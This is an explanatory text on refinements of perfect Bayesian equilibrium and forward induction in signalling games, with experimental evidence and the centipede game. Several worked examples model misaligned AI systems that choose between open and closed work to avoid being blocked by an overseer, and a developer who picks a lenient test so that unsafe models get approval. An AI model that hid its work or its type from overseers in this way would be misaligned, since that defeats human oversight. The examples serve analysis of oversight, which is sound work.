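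## Do all definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium restrict beliefs equally?

Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets a surprised player believe anything, while sequential equilibrium derives every player's beliefs from the same trembles. Much applied work uses various definitions in between and calls them all perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Battigalli (2026), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, calls the result a mess, in which economists everywhere apply a concept that has no universally accepted definition.

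Modellers have good reasons to want an intermediate concept. Watson (2025), in *Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium*, points out that constructing a suitable sequence of trembles is laborious in complicated games, and that some applications need a wider range of beliefs than trembles allow. Many applications also give players infinitely many moves, such as choosing any price or any test, but Kreps and Wilson defined sequential equilibrium only for finite games.

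The usual shortcut is to require Bayes' rule "whenever possible". *A Formal Definition of Perfect Bayesian Equilibrium for Extensive Games* shows that in some games it is unclear what this phrase means. It could require Bayes' rule only on the equilibrium path. It could also require a player who has formed a belief after a surprise to apply Bayes' rule to later moves, or to the parts of the others' behaviour that the surprise did not concern. The definitions differ largely in how much of this off-path updating they require.

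### Judging each player by its own moves

*Perfect Bayesian equilibrium and sequential equilibrium* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1991) gives the standard definition, which covers multi-stage games with observed actions and independent types. In these games, chance draws each player's type independently, and each player learns only its own. The players then move simultaneously in each stage, and everyone sees the moves before the next stage begins.

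Suppose two AI systems, X and Y, are each misaligned with probability 0.1. In the first stage, an aligned X always works openly and a misaligned X does so half the time. Both types of Y are expected to accept their task. The overseers then see X work openly and Y refuse. This combination had probability zero, so weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium lets them believe anything about either system.

Under Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions, the overseers judge X by what X did, which lowers their probability that X is misaligned to about 5 per cent, as in the disclosure game. Y's refusal cannot change this, because Y does not know X's type and so cannot signal it, a principle known as "no signalling what you don't know". The refusal may change beliefs about Y in any way, since neither type of Y refuses in equilibrium. Suppose the overseers now think Y is misaligned with probability 0.6. They must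 then update from that belief by Bayes' rule. If a misaligned Y would refuse a second task with probability 1/2 and an aligned Y with probability 1/4, a second refusal raises the probability to 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75.

In general, let $h$ be the history so far, $a$ the list of moves the players have just made, and $a_i$ player $i$'s own move. The others' belief about player $i$'s type $\theta_i$ becomes

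$$\mu(\theta_i\mid h,a)=\frac{\mu(\theta_i\mid h)\,\sigma_i(a_i\mid h,\theta_i)}{\sum_{\theta_i'}\mu(\theta_i'\mid h)\,\sigma_i(a_i\mid h,\theta_i')}$$

whenever the denominator is positive, even if $h$ is off path or another player has just done something unexpected. If the denominator is zero, the new belief is free, but it may still depend only on $h$ and $a_i$. Beliefs about different players' types must also remain independent of each other. Manea (2010), in *14.126 Game Theory*, adds to the list that any two players should hold the same belief about a third. Consistency implies all these conditions.

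Other definitions of perfect Bayesian equilibrium restrict beliefs much less. Battigalli's own minimal version requires each player to update its previous belief by Bayes' rule where possible, and not to change its beliefs about the other players merely because of its own move. Under this version, two observers may draw opposite conclusions from the same unexpected move. An observer may also revise its belief about player 1's type because player 2, who knows nothing about that type, made an unexpected move. Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions forbid this last revision.

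### Updating one part at a time

Many games fall outside Fudenberg and Tirole's class, including those in which one player designs a test for another to rely on. Watson gives an example that we can adapt to AI. A model is safe or unsafe with equal probability, and its developer does not know which. The developer chooses a test, and a regulator sees the test and its result before approving or rejecting the model. The regulator gets 0 from rejecting the model, 1 from approving it if it is safe, and −2 from approving it if it is unsafe. The developer always wants approval.

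The regulator is willing to approve a model if it thinks the probability that the model is safe is at least 2/3. The developer's best test therefore passes every safe model and half of the unsafe ones. A model that passes is then safe with probability 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25) = 2/3, and the developer gets approval with probability 3/4. Most researchers would report this as the solution.

In another weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium, the developer chooses a perfectly accurate test and wins approval only half the time. If the developer chose the lenient test instead and the model passed, the regulator would be certain that the model was unsafe. The regulator would thus infer from the developer's choice of test something the developer does not know. Sequential equilibrium would rule this out if there were finitely many tests, but here the developer can choose from a continuum.

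Watson's plain consistency deals with such cases. It represents a player's belief as a probability distribution over complete strategies for everyone, including chance, so that one object describes both how play got here and what will happen next. Suppose that these strategies divide into two parts, $L$ and the rest, which the player considers independent. The player then learns that part $L$ lies in some set $E_L$ and that the rest lies in some other set. Bayes' rule fails for the whole if the player had given the second fact probability zero. But if $E_L$ had positive probability, the player can still update that part alone:

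$$p'_L(X_L)=\frac{p_L(X_L\cap E_L)}{p_L(E_L)},$$

where $p_L$ and $p'_L$ are the old and new beliefs about part $L$, and $X_L$ is any set of possibilities for it. The player must also continue to treat the two parts as independent.

The testing game separates the developer's choice of test from the model's safety and the result each test would give. Only the choice is a surprise, so the regulator must still update as usual after a pass on the lenient test and conclude that the model is safe with probability 2/3. If the lenient test were slightly stricter, the regulator would strictly prefer to approve after a pass. The developer would then abandon the accurate test, and the equilibrium in which it chooses that test would disappear.

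Watson proved that plain consistency implies subgame perfection even when it is applied only to observations that separate into two parts. In finite games with a sender or a test designer, full plain consistency restricts beliefs about chance's move exactly as sequential equilibrium's consistency condition does. It requires less agreement between players, because it governs each player's updating separately.

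### Falling back on the next most plausible story

Bonanno takes a different approach, based on the Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (AGM) theory of how to revise beliefs after learning something that contradicts them. Suppose you think a colleague is at the office, with home the next most plausible place and a trip abroad the least plausible. If you learn that the office is closed, you conclude that the colleague is at home. If you learn instead that the colleague has left the country, you conclude that they are abroad. In each case, you discard the possibilities that the information excludes and believe the most plausible one that remains. Bonanno (2010), in *A characterization of sequential equilibrium in terms of AGM belief revision*, uses the fact that, with finitely many possibilities, a way of revising beliefs satisfies the AGM axioms exactly when some plausibility ranking can produce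 it.

In *AGM-consistency and perfect Bayesian equilibrium. Part I*, Bonanno (2010) applies this to games by ranking all histories (sequences of moves from the start of the game) by plausibility. All players share the ranking. Adding a move that the strategy uses leaves a history as plausible as before, and adding a move it never uses makes the history less plausible. An assessment is AGM-consistent if, under some such ranking, each player gives positive probability to exactly the most plausible histories in each information set. Bonanno's perfect Bayesian equilibrium also requires sequential rationality and a form of Bayes' rule that applies among equally plausible histories.

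In one of Bonanno's examples, the ranking excludes a subgame-perfect equilibrium. Player 1 can choose A, choose B or end the game, and ends it. If player 1 chose B, player 2 would choose between D and E, and plans to choose D. Player 3 cannot distinguish A, B followed by D, and B followed by E, and threatens a response that is best only after B followed by E. The equilibrium is subgame perfect because the game has no smaller subgame. But B followed by D is as plausible as B, while B followed by E is less plausible, so player 3 cannot assign any probability to B followed by E and has no reason to carry out the threat.

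Bonanno proved that every sequential equilibrium satisfies this definition, and that every equilibrium satisfying it is subgame perfect. The ranking is weaker than the orders of improbability that characterise consistency, because it doesn't record how much less plausible one history is than another. A surprising move may therefore reduce plausibility more at one position than at another, even if the player making it cannot tell the two positions apart. In the launch game, the launch of a misaligned AI can rank above the launch of an aligned one, so the equilibrium in which the deployer waits still satisfies the definition. Bonanno states the missing condition, which is that the histories can be numbered in order of plausibility so that a move adds the same amount at every position in an information set. This condition would prevent the overseer from being certain of misalignment, but the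 ranking alone would still not fix the probability at 0.1.

### A tree on which two definitions disagree

The following tree adapts one of Watson's and adds payoffs. An operator decides whether to turn an AI system on. An engineer, who does not see this decision, gives the system low, medium or high access with probabilities 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. If the system is on and has medium or high access, an auditor decides whether to allow it, without knowing which of the two levels it has. Payoffs are listed for the operator, then the auditor, and the engineer always gets 0.

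```
Operator
├─ off ── Engineer: low, medium or high ── 0, 0
└─ on ─── Engineer
          ├─ low (0.2) ───── 0, 0
          ├─ medium (0.2) ── Auditor: allow (1, −1) or stop (−1, 0)
          └─ high (0.6) ──── Auditor: allow (1, 1) or stop (−1, 0)
```

Suppose the operator plans to leave the system off because the auditor would stop it. Under plain consistency, an auditor who is called in is surprised by what the operator did but not by what the engineer did, so the probability of medium access is 0.2/0.8, or 1/4. Trembles lead to the same belief. Allowing the system then gives the auditor 1/2 on average, while stopping it gives 0, so the auditor allows it. The operator would therefore get 0.8 from turning the system on, and the equilibrium fails.

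Bonanno's definition allows the equilibrium. Medium and high access are equally plausible after the operator's surprising move, so both must have positive probability, but their ratio can take any value. Bonanno's form of Bayes' rule would fix the ratio only through the engineer's position after "on", and the engineer, who expects "off", gives that position probability zero. The auditor can therefore assign probability 0.9 to medium access and stop the system.

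In the game with two inspectors, the definitions differ in the opposite direction. Plain consistency allows each inspector to expect a different model after a surprise release, so the developer may still withhold both. Bonanno's shared ranking rules this out. Neither definition is therefore stricter in every game.

### Requiring optimality under every consistent belief

Under all these definitions, strategies form an equilibrium if at least one permitted system of beliefs supports them, and the modeller may choose which. In *Agnostic Sequential Rationality*, Milchtaich (2023) objects that this choice is often arbitrary. Players can learn a convention about how to act by following it, but they never reach the off-path information sets where these beliefs apply. Milchtaich's agnostic sequential equilibrium instead requires the strategies to form a sequential equilibrium with every consistent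 system of beliefs.

To test whether a reply is best under every consistent belief, Milchtaich considers only the smallest sets of deviations that could explain how play reached an information set. For the parent who hears one of two twins giggling, there are two such explanations, one for each girl. Every consistent belief is an average of the beliefs these minimal explanations produce, and expected payoffs average in the same way. A reply that is best under each minimal explanation is therefore best under every consistent belief.

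In one of Milchtaich's examples, player 1 can leave with a payoff of $\alpha$, or stay and choose L or R without player 2 seeing which. Player 2 then chooses $l$ or $r$, and gets 1 for answering L with $l$ or R with $r$, and 0 otherwise. Player 1 gets 2 if player 2 chooses $l$ and 0 if player 2 chooses $r$. For any positive $\alpha$, there is a sequential equilibrium in which player 1 leaves and player 2 plans to answer $r$, believing that player 1 would have chosen R after staying. This equilibrium is not agnostic, because $l$ would be the better reply if player 1 had chosen L. If $\alpha$ is below 2, there is an agnostic equilibrium in which player 1 chooses L and player 2 answers $l$. If $\alpha$ is above 2, player 1 should leave whatever player 2 plans, but no agnostic equilibrium exists because neither reply is best against both L and R. Milchtaich therefore also defines a set-valued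 version, which can specify that player 1 leaves without specifying player 2's reply.

The disclosure game has no agnostic equilibrium either. Both of its pooling outcomes depend on the overseer being suspicious of whichever way of working is off path, but consistency also permits every other belief there. Narrowing the range of permitted beliefs makes the agnostic requirement easier to meet but sequential equilibrium harder to achieve.

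### Games with infinitely many moves

Myerson and Reny (2020), in *Perfect Conditional ε-Equilibria of Multi-Stage Games with Infinite Sets of Signals*, show how the analysis of an infinite game can go wrong when we allow only a finite list of moves, find the sequential equilibria, and then lengthen the list. In their example, chance chooses $\theta=1$ with probability 1/4 and $\theta=2$ with probability 3/4. Player 1, who does not see $\theta$, chooses a number $x$ between 0 and 1. Player 2 sees only $x^\theta$ and guesses $\theta$, getting a payoff of 1 for a correct guess. Player 1 gets a payoff of 1 whenever Player 2 guesses 1.

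Suppose that player 1 may use only the numbers 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. If player 2 sees 0.9, $\theta$ must be 1, because the square root of 0.9 is about 0.949, which is not on the list. So player 1 can secure a payoff of 1/4 by choosing 0.9. The same argument applies to a finer list, since it also has a largest number below 1. In the original, infinite game, however, player 1 could choose 0.949 and deceive player 2 whenever $\theta=2$, for a payoff of 3/4. Player 2 therefore cannot trust such a signal, and player 1 gets 0 in every Nash equilibrium of that game.

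Applying trembles directly to the infinite game does not work either, because no probability distribution can give positive probability to each of uncountably many moves. Most chance events also have probability zero, so if only the players tremble, a surprised player will blame another player for what might have been a rare chance event. Myerson and Reny give an example in which this bias rules out every strategy except strictly dominated ones, which are worse than some alternative whatever the other players do.

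Myerson and Reny therefore perturb the players' strategies and the chance probabilities. Each move and almost every chance event eventually gets positive probability along their family of perturbations, but no single perturbation gives them all positive probability. A strategy profile is a perfect conditional ε-equilibrium if nearby perturbed strategies come within $\varepsilon$ of the best available payoff after every set of signals that has positive probability. In finite games, the limits of these equilibria as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero are exactly the strategies of sequential equilibria. In infinite games, the strategies may have no limit, so they take limits of the probabilities of outcomes instead, and prove that these limits exist for a large class of games.

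*Perfect regular equilibrium* (2018) notes that Fudenberg and Tirole's definition can violate subgame perfection in games with a continuum of types and strategies, and replaces Bayes' rule with a more general form of conditional probability. Watson extends plain consistency to infinite games in a similar way.

| Definition | What it demands off path | Comparison with sequential equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
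| Weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium | Optimal play under some belief | Coincides in the disclosure game; allows more in the launch game |
| Fudenberg and Tirole's conditions | Judge each player's type by that player's moves; resume Bayes' rule after a surprise | Coincides in the disclosure game; can allow more in longer games |
| Plain consistency | Update independent parts separately | Same beliefs about chance in finite testing games; allows more with two inspectors |
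| AGM-consistency with Bayes' rule | Share one plausibility ranking | Coincides with two inspectors; allows more in the launch game |
| Agnostic sequential equilibrium | Optimal play under every consistent belief | Stricter; coincides if only one belief is consistent at each information set |
| Perfect conditional ε-equilibrium | Nearly optimal play under small perturbations | Limits coincide in all finite games |

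### What to check when authors do not specify the definition

Watson looked at ten articles about senders or designers of information that appeared in the five leading general economics journals in 2022 and 2023. One named perfect Bayesian equilibrium without defining it, and seven did not analyse a fully specified game. A reader of such articles should first find the unexpected moves on which the equilibrium depends, and the beliefs the authors assign after them. If other beliefs would support the same responses, the choice of definition hardly matters.

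The choice also matters little in a signalling game like the disclosure game, where every definition in the table except the agnostic one places no restriction on the belief after an unexpected move. In other games, the reader should check whether the player who made the move knew the information that others infer from it, whether everyone who saw the move draws the same inference, and whether they update that inference as play continues. Manea recommends using sequential equilibrium instead, because the literature has no single clear definition of perfect Bayesian equilibrium. In a finite game, a reader can apply this advice to a paper that did not follow it, by looking for trembles that produce the beliefs the paper assumes.

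## Can the motive behind a surprising move narrow the beliefs further?

Under consistency, a surprising move counts as a slip, and in a signalling game the modeller can choose how often each type slips. The overseer in the disclosure game may therefore take open work as evidence of misalignment. But an AI that unexpectedly works openly may have meant to do so. Under forward induction, the overseer interprets the surprising move as a deliberate choice and asks which type could gain from it. This assumes that the overseer still regards the AI as rational after the surprise.

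### The intuitive criterion

Cho and Kreps turned this reasoning into a test, the intuitive criterion, in the paper that introduced the beer-quiche game. Fix an equilibrium, let $u^*(t)$ be the payoff it gives to type $t$, and pick a move $m$ that no type makes in it. For any group of types $K$, let $BR(K,m)$ be the set of responses to $m$ that are optimal for the receiver under some belief that gives probability only to types in $K$. With $T$ for the set of all types, the types that could at least break even by making the move are

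$$D(m)=\Big\{t\in T:\ u^*(t)\le \max_{a\in BR(T,m)}u(t,m,a)\Big\}.$$

Any other type would lose by choosing $m$ even if the receiver responded as favourably as any belief could justify. The receiver must therefore give such types probability zero. The equilibrium fails the criterion if some type $t$ would then be sure to gain, meaning that

$$\min_{a\in BR(D(m),m)}u(t,m,a)>u^*(t).$$

Zeng (2025), in *Persuasive Selection in Signaling Games*, points out that the two steps use opposite extremes. A type is excluded only if it would lose from the move even under the most favorable response, while the equilibrium fails only if some type would gain from the move even under the least favorable response still allowed.

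In one outcome of the disclosure game, both types work closed and the overseer approves. The misaligned AI gets 3, and working openly would leave it worse off, with 2 if the overseer approved and 0 if the overseer blocked it. The aligned AI gets 2 and could get 3 by working openly. The overseer must therefore attribute open work to an aligned AI and approve it. Knowing this, the aligned AI switches to open work, and the equilibrium fails.

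Cho and Kreps motivated the criterion informally by imagining a speech that accompanies the surprising move. Here the AI would tell the overseer that it must be aligned, because a misaligned AI would have no reason to work openly. A misaligned AI could say the same words, but working openly would give it a payoff of at most 2 instead of 3.

The outcome in which both types work openly survives. The aligned AI gets 3 from open work and could get at most 2 from closed work, whereas the misaligned AI gets 2 from open work and could get 3 from closed work. The overseer must therefore attribute closed work to a misaligned AI, a belief that weak perfect Bayesian equilibrium allowed but did not require. The overseer would then block the work, leaving the misaligned AI with 1, so neither type switches.

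Only this outcome of the disclosure game passes, but it does not help the overseer find misaligned AIs. The misaligned AIs work openly along with the aligned ones, the overseer approves them all, and one approved AI in ten is misaligned. The overseer does no better than when everybody worked closed. The overseer would correctly identify a misaligned AI that worked closed, so none does.

### When several types could gain

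The intuitive criterion excludes a type only if that type could not gain at all from the surprising move. Suppose a misaligned AI also prefers open work, but less strongly than an aligned one. Working openly adds 1 to the aligned AI's payoff and 0.4 to the misaligned AI's, and working closed adds nothing. If both work closed and the overseer approves, each gets 2. If the overseer approved open work, they would get 3 and 2.4, so both could gain and the criterion excludes neither. The overseer may again believe that open work comes from a misaligned AI, and its threat to block open work keeps both types working closed.

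However, the misaligned AI needs a higher chance of approval to gain from working openly. If the overseer approves open work with probability $r$, the aligned AI gets $1+2r$ and gains when $r$ is above 0.5. The misaligned AI gets $0.4+2r$ and gains only when $r$ is above 0.8. Any response that tempts the misaligned AI therefore also tempts the aligned one, while values of $r$ between 0.5 and 0.8 tempt only the aligned AI.

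Banks and Sobel (1987), in *Equilibrium Selection in Signaling Games*, based stronger refinements on such comparisons. Let $D_t(m)$ be the set of responses to $m$ that would make type $t$ strictly better off than in equilibrium, and $D^0_t(m)$ the set that would leave it equally well off. Responses may be random, but each must be optimal for the receiver under some belief. The refinement known as D1 gives type $t$ probability zero after $m$ if there is another type $t'$ with

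$$D_t(m)\cup D^0_t(m)\subseteq D_{t'}(m).$$

Type $t'$ would strictly gain whenever type $t$ would gain or break even. In the modified game, D1 excludes the misaligned AI, so the overseer approves open work and the closed outcome fails.

Divinity is milder than D1. It lets the receiver still believe the move came from the less easily tempted type, but with no higher probability than before the move. In the modified game, this is enough to rule out blocking, because the overseer would need a probability of misalignment of 0.5 to justify it and divinity limits that probability to 0.1. The two refinements would disagree if open work were riskier to approve, so that the overseer approved it only when the probability of misalignment was below 0.05. Divinity would then let the overseer keep its prior of 0.1 and block, while D1 would still require it to approve.

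Even D1 can fail to rule out a doubtful equilibrium, because it compares types one pair at a time. In an example from Wolitzky's lecture, a firm of high, medium or low quality decides whether to hire a worker, who would like to match effort to the firm's quality. In one equilibrium no firm hires, because the worker would assume that a firm that did was of low quality and would make little effort. D1 cannot exclude the low-quality firm, because neither of the other two is keener to hire under every response the worker might make. If the worker mixes between high and low effort at odds that leave the low-quality firm indifferent, the high-quality firm would want to hire but the medium-quality one would not. If the worker instead mixes between medium and low effort at such odds, only the medium-quality firm would want to hire. One of the two is always keener than the low-quality firm, but which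 one depends on the worker's response. A stricter test called "never a weak best response" (NWBR) excludes the low-quality firm on these grounds, so the equilibrium fails.

### Stability against every tremble

All these tests originate in Kohlberg and Mertens's *On the Strategic Stability of Equilibria* (1986), which returned to trembles but required survival under all small ones. Selten's test requires an equilibrium to survive only one sequence of trembles, which the modeller may choose. Roughly, a set of equilibria is stable if every game with small enough trembles has an equilibrium close to the set, and no smaller closed set has this property. Kohlberg and Mertens defined stability for sets because different trembles may lead to different nearby equilibria.

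The closed outcome of the original disclosure game passed Selten's test when misaligned AIs opened their work by mistake far more often than aligned ones. The outcome fails the test if both types make this mistake equally often. An overseer who sees open work then keeps its prior of 0.1 and approves, so aligned AIs start opening their work on purpose. Misaligned AIs cannot restore the overseer's suspicion by opening their work more often too, because doing so would leave them worse off.

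The open outcome survives even unfavourable trembles. Suppose that aligned AIs work closed by mistake once in 1,000 times, and misaligned ones far less often. If the overseer took closed work for an honest mistake and approved it, misaligned AIs would want to work closed. But if they do so just 9 times in 1,000, closed work is equally likely to come from either type. The overseer can then approve half of it, which leaves misaligned AIs indifferent between working open and working closed. These choices form an equilibrium of the game with trembles, and nearly all work is still open.

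Kohlberg and Mertens proved that every finite game has a stable set. Cho and Sobel (1990) used this to show that belief-based refinements of signalling games always leave at least one equilibrium. Except for special payoffs, every stable outcome of a signalling game is universally divine, meaning it satisfies a close relative of D1 that allows belief only in the types most easily tempted to deviate.

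### What the absence of the move would reveal

Cho and Kreps reported an objection to the intuitive criterion by the economist Joseph Stiglitz. He argued that if the receiver would attribute a surprising move to one type, it should also draw a conclusion when that move does not occur, but the criterion leaves the receiver's beliefs about the sender's type after the expected move unchanged.

Zeng works through the objection in Spence's model of education. A worker's productivity is 1 or 2, employers pay the productivity they expect, and $m$ units of education cost the worker $m$ divided by productivity. Suppose only 1 per cent of workers have low productivity. If nobody gets any education, everyone earns 1.99. A worker who unexpectedly got 0.015 units and was paid 2 as a result would end up with 1.985 if their productivity were low and 1.9925 if it were high. Only a high-productivity worker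 could gain, so the criterion rules out the equilibrium without education. The only outcome left is one in which high-productivity workers get one full unit of education and end up with 1.5, while the others get none and earn 1. Everyone is worse off than with no education, however rare low-productivity workers are.

Suppose employers take this reasoning further. If all high-productivity workers get 0.015 units of education, anyone without education must have low productivity and earns 1. Low-productivity workers would rather get the 0.015 units too. Employers who anticipate this pay workers with that much education 1.99 instead of 2. A high-productivity worker then ends up with 1.9825, which is less than before, so the deviation that broke the equilibrium no longer makes that worker better off.

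In the disclosure game, the same reasoning gives the same answer as the intuitive criterion. If aligned AIs switch to open work, only misaligned AIs still do closed work, so the overseer blocks it. Misaligned AIs then get 1 from closed work but would get 2 from open work, so they switch too. Open work then no longer identifies the aligned type, but the overseer still approves it based on its prior. The aligned AI keeps its payoff of 3, so it still has a reason to switch.

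Mailath, Okuno-Fujiwara and Postlewaite (1993), in *Belief-Based Refinements in Signalling Games*, proposed comparing whole equilibria, so that beliefs about every move fit together. Equilibrium A defeats equilibrium B if three conditions hold. Some types make a move in A that no type makes in B. Those types all do at least as well in A as in B, and at least one does better. The receiver's belief about that move in B does not reflect this. In the education example, there is an equilibrium in which everyone gets 0.001 units of education. Both types end up with about 1.99, so this equilibrium defeats the one in which they separate.

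Undefeated equilibrium avoids Stiglitz's objection but often leaves several equilibria. It cannot select an equilibrium in the disclosure game, where neither equilibrium defeats the other because the aligned AI does better when everyone works openly and the misaligned AI does better when everyone works closed.

Zeng's own criterion, persuasiveness, can select between equilibria that the types rank differently. The types who prefer a new equilibrium are assumed to move to it first, and the test is whether the others would then rather follow than be identified by staying behind. If aligned AIs move to open work, misaligned ones would follow, as shown above. If misaligned AIs move to closed work, aligned ones would not follow, because the overseer would approve any remaining open work and they would keep their payoff of 3. Persuasiveness therefore selects the open outcome.

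The same outcome emerges without speeches if the receiver must give up a little payoff to learn what the sender did. Wolitzky describes such a model by Tommaso Denti (2021) and applies it to the beer-quiche game, from which the disclosure game takes its payoffs. An overseer that expects only closed work has no reason to check how the work was done, so it cannot carry out a threat to block open work. Aligned AIs can then work openly without risk. Misaligned AIs mostly work openly too, but do closed work just often enough to make checking worthwhile. As the payoff lost by checking goes to zero, so does the share of closed work.

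### A use of the criterion in 2026

The intuitive criterion is still in regular use despite the objection. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Li, 2026) applies it to contracts that one side may break. In the main example, a borrower offers an interest rate, an investor decides how much to lend, and the borrower then either repays with interest or defaults and loses an endowment. Only the borrower knows the size of the endowment. A large endowment makes default costly, so it gives the borrower more commitment power, which is the ability to bind itself to repay.

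In some equilibria, well-endowed borrowers, who repay, share an interest rate with poorly endowed borrowers, who default. Li uses the criterion to rule out all of these equilibria. Because some of the borrowers default, the investor lends them less than an investor certain of repayment would lend at the same rate. Suppose a borrower unexpectedly offers a lower rate, chosen so that even an investor certain of repayment would lend slightly less than the investor lends in equilibrium. Li shows that a borrower who means to repay could still gain, because the lower rate outweighs the slightly smaller loan. A borrower who means to default would never pay the interest, so it would gain nothing from the lower rate and lose from the smaller loan. The investor must therefore conclude that the offer comes from a borrower who will repay, and borrowers who mean to repay would then abandon the shared rate.

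In the remaining outcome, every borrower does only as well as the borrower with the smallest endowment would if that endowment were public. By Li's formula, if the smallest endowment is 5/16, every borrower offers 25 per cent interest and gets a payoff of 3/16. A borrower publicly known to have an endowment of 3/4 would offer 50 per cent and get 1/4. The result does not depend on the prior probability that a borrower has the smallest endowment, and the same insensitivity made the criterion's answer suspect in the education model.

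### How people play signalling games

Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990; journal version 1994) tested the refinements against each other in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*. Students at three American universities and technical staff at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory played in 13 sessions. In each period, a computer paired six people at random and told each sender which of two equally likely types they were. The sender chose one of three messages, and the receiver saw it and then chose one of three actions. Each game usually lasted ten periods, and each point was worth 25 cents.

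Six of the games had two pooling equilibria, only one of which passed the refinement being tested. The table gives the percentage of outcomes in periods 6 to 10 that matched each equilibrium.

| Equilibria in the game | More refined | Less refined | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential or only Nash | 73 | 22 | 5 |
| Intuitive or only sequential | 68 | 3 | 29 |
| Divine or only intuitive | 43 | 10 | 47 |
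| Universally divine or only divine | 37 | 32 | 31 |
| NWBR or only universally divine | 20 | 43 | 37 |
| Stable or only NWBR | 56 | 6 | 38 |

The intuitive criterion did well in the game built to test it. In one 20-period session, every outcome in the last ten periods was the intuitive one. But the refinements are nested, so both equilibria in the next game also pass the intuitive criterion, and people reached one or the other only 53 per cent of the time. Banks and colleagues concluded that no refinement predicts well in every game. Senders often failed to pool as the equilibria require. In the game testing the intuitive criterion, 90 per cent of one type sent the intuitive message, but only 50 per cent of the other did.

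Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt's 1992 experiment helps to explain why success varies between games. *Equilibrium and Equilibration in Signalling Game Experiments* (Suehiro, 2007, in Japanese) describes its two main games. A worker, who has high ability with probability 2/3, chooses whether to get an education, and an employer then assigns a managerial or a simple job. As in the disclosure game, there are two pooling equilibria, and only the one with education passes the intuitive criterion. People played each game in two sessions with changing partners, for 8 rounds in the first game and 12 in the second.

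In the first game, play settled on the intuitive equilibrium, which accounted for more than two-thirds of outcomes even in the first four rounds. In the second game, play settled on the unintuitive equilibrium, which accounted for 49 per cent of outcomes in the first six rounds and more than two-thirds in the last six. Between those two halves, the number of workers who chose education fell from 31 of 72 to 16 of 72.

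Suehiro traces the difference to how people first played. A worker who can't predict the employer's choice might treat the two jobs as equally likely. In the second game, a low-ability worker would then expect 130 points with education and 100 without, while a high-ability worker would expect 100 with education and 160 without. Workers tended to start with the choices these payoffs favor, so employers learned to give the managerial job to those without education, and low-ability workers began to skip education too. In the first game, high-ability workers who make the same naive calculation choose education, and the others follow them. Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, confirmed that changing the payoffs without changing the equilibria can make the less refined equilibrium more common.

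Suehiro doubts that this refutes the intuitive criterion, which concerns what employers should believe about a move nobody makes. In the early rounds of the second game, employers had seen 31 educated workers, 11 of them with low ability, and may have formed their beliefs from that experience. The criterion also had some success in a more complicated game, in which an established firm sets a price to discourage a competitor. Three of that game's seven sequential equilibria pass the criterion, and play settled on one of those three, but only after about 48 rounds.

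The intuitive criterion predicted choices worst when it conflicted with undefeated equilibrium. Schmidt and Buell (2014), in *Decision Making Under Information Asymmetry*, had 228 people play firms that choose how many stores to open and investors who value the firms accordingly. In one of the six scenarios, firms with good and poor prospects would get 84 and 63 cents if they pooled, but 67 and 52 cents if they separated as the intuitive criterion predicts. Across all scenarios, 63.5 per cent of the firms' decisions matched the undefeated equilibrium. Between 17.1 and 29.4 per cent matched the intuitive one, depending on the scenario, although random choice would have matched it a third of the time. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* also found that the logic behind the criterion often predicts badly when another equilibrium is better for everyone. These results do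 not show that people compare equilibria as the theory describes, since a player who only looked for the higher payoff would often make the same choice.

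## Is it reasonable to keep assuming rationality after a surprise?

We can interpret an unexpected move as deliberate, as in forward induction, or as a slip, as under consistency. Either way, we still assume some rationality on the player's part, although the surprise may be evidence against it. Game theorists have debated this mostly using the centipede game, which Robert Rosenthal introduced in 1981. Two players take turns choosing whether to stop the game or continue. The payoffs below come from *Strong Belief and Forward Induction Reasoning* (Battigalli and Siniscalchi, 2002). Ann moves first, and each player has at most two turns.

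| How play ends | Ann's payoff | Bob's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Ann stops at her first turn | 1 | 0 |
| Bob stops at his first turn | 0 | 2 |
| Ann stops at her second turn | 3 | 1 |
| Bob stops at his second turn | 2 | 4 |
| Nobody stops | 5 | 3 |

Backward induction solves the game from the end. At his last turn, Bob gets 4 by stopping and 3 by continuing, so he stops. Ann foresees this and stops at her second turn to get 3 instead of 2. Bob therefore stops at his first turn to get 2 instead of 1, and Ann stops at her first turn to get 1 instead of 0. Stopping at every turn is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, even though both players would do better if play reached Ann's second turn.

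Suppose that Ann continues. Bob had planned to stop because he expected Ann, being rational and expecting him to be rational too, to stop at her next turn. But if she had followed the whole argument, she would have stopped already. Let $p$ be the probability Bob now gives to Ann continuing again. If he continues, he gets 1 if she stops and 4 if she continues, since he can then stop himself. His expected payoff is $1+3p$, which is more than the 2 he gets by stopping now if $p$ is above 1/3. Stopping, as backward induction recommends, is therefore optimal only if Bob is still at least two-thirds confident that Ann will stop at her next turn, even though he has just seen her continue when the same argument predicted she would stop.

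### Aumann's theorem and its critics

A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Robert Aumann proved in *Backward induction and common knowledge of rationality* (1995) that if the players' rationality is common knowledge, and each player sees all earlier moves, play follows backward induction. Aumann calls a player rational at a position if there is no other plan that the player knows would give a higher payoff from there. The theorem requires rationality at every position, including those the players know they will never reach. Aumann calls this condition substantive rationality. He also assumed payoffs for which backward induction has a unique answer. *A tutorial for computer scientists on finite extensive games with perfect information* (2022) notes that it is enough to rule out ties that matter to the player making a choice.

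Cristina Bicchieri and Philip Reny objected that common knowledge of rationality is self-defeating. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory*, Pacuit and Roy explain the objection with a centipede game in which Ann has two turns and Bob has one. Ann will stop at once if both players are rational, Bob knows that Ann is rational, and Ann knows that Bob is rational and that he knows she is. But if Bob also knows everything Ann knows, he can work out that she will stop. If he then gets to move, something he thought he knew was false. Pacuit and Roy suggest that Ann either made a mistake or doubted that Bob was rational or that he believed she was. In either case, rationality was not common knowledge. Reny also argued that rationality can remain common knowledge at every position only in trivial games, where backward induction reaches every position.

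Ken Binmore has argued since 1987 that rational players need not follow backward induction after someone has departed from it. In the game above, if Bob decides that Ann is the sort of player who keeps going, he should continue. A rational Ann might then continue so that Bob mistakes her for that sort of player, an idea developed in reputation models. She would get 3 at her second turn, compared with 1 for stopping at once.

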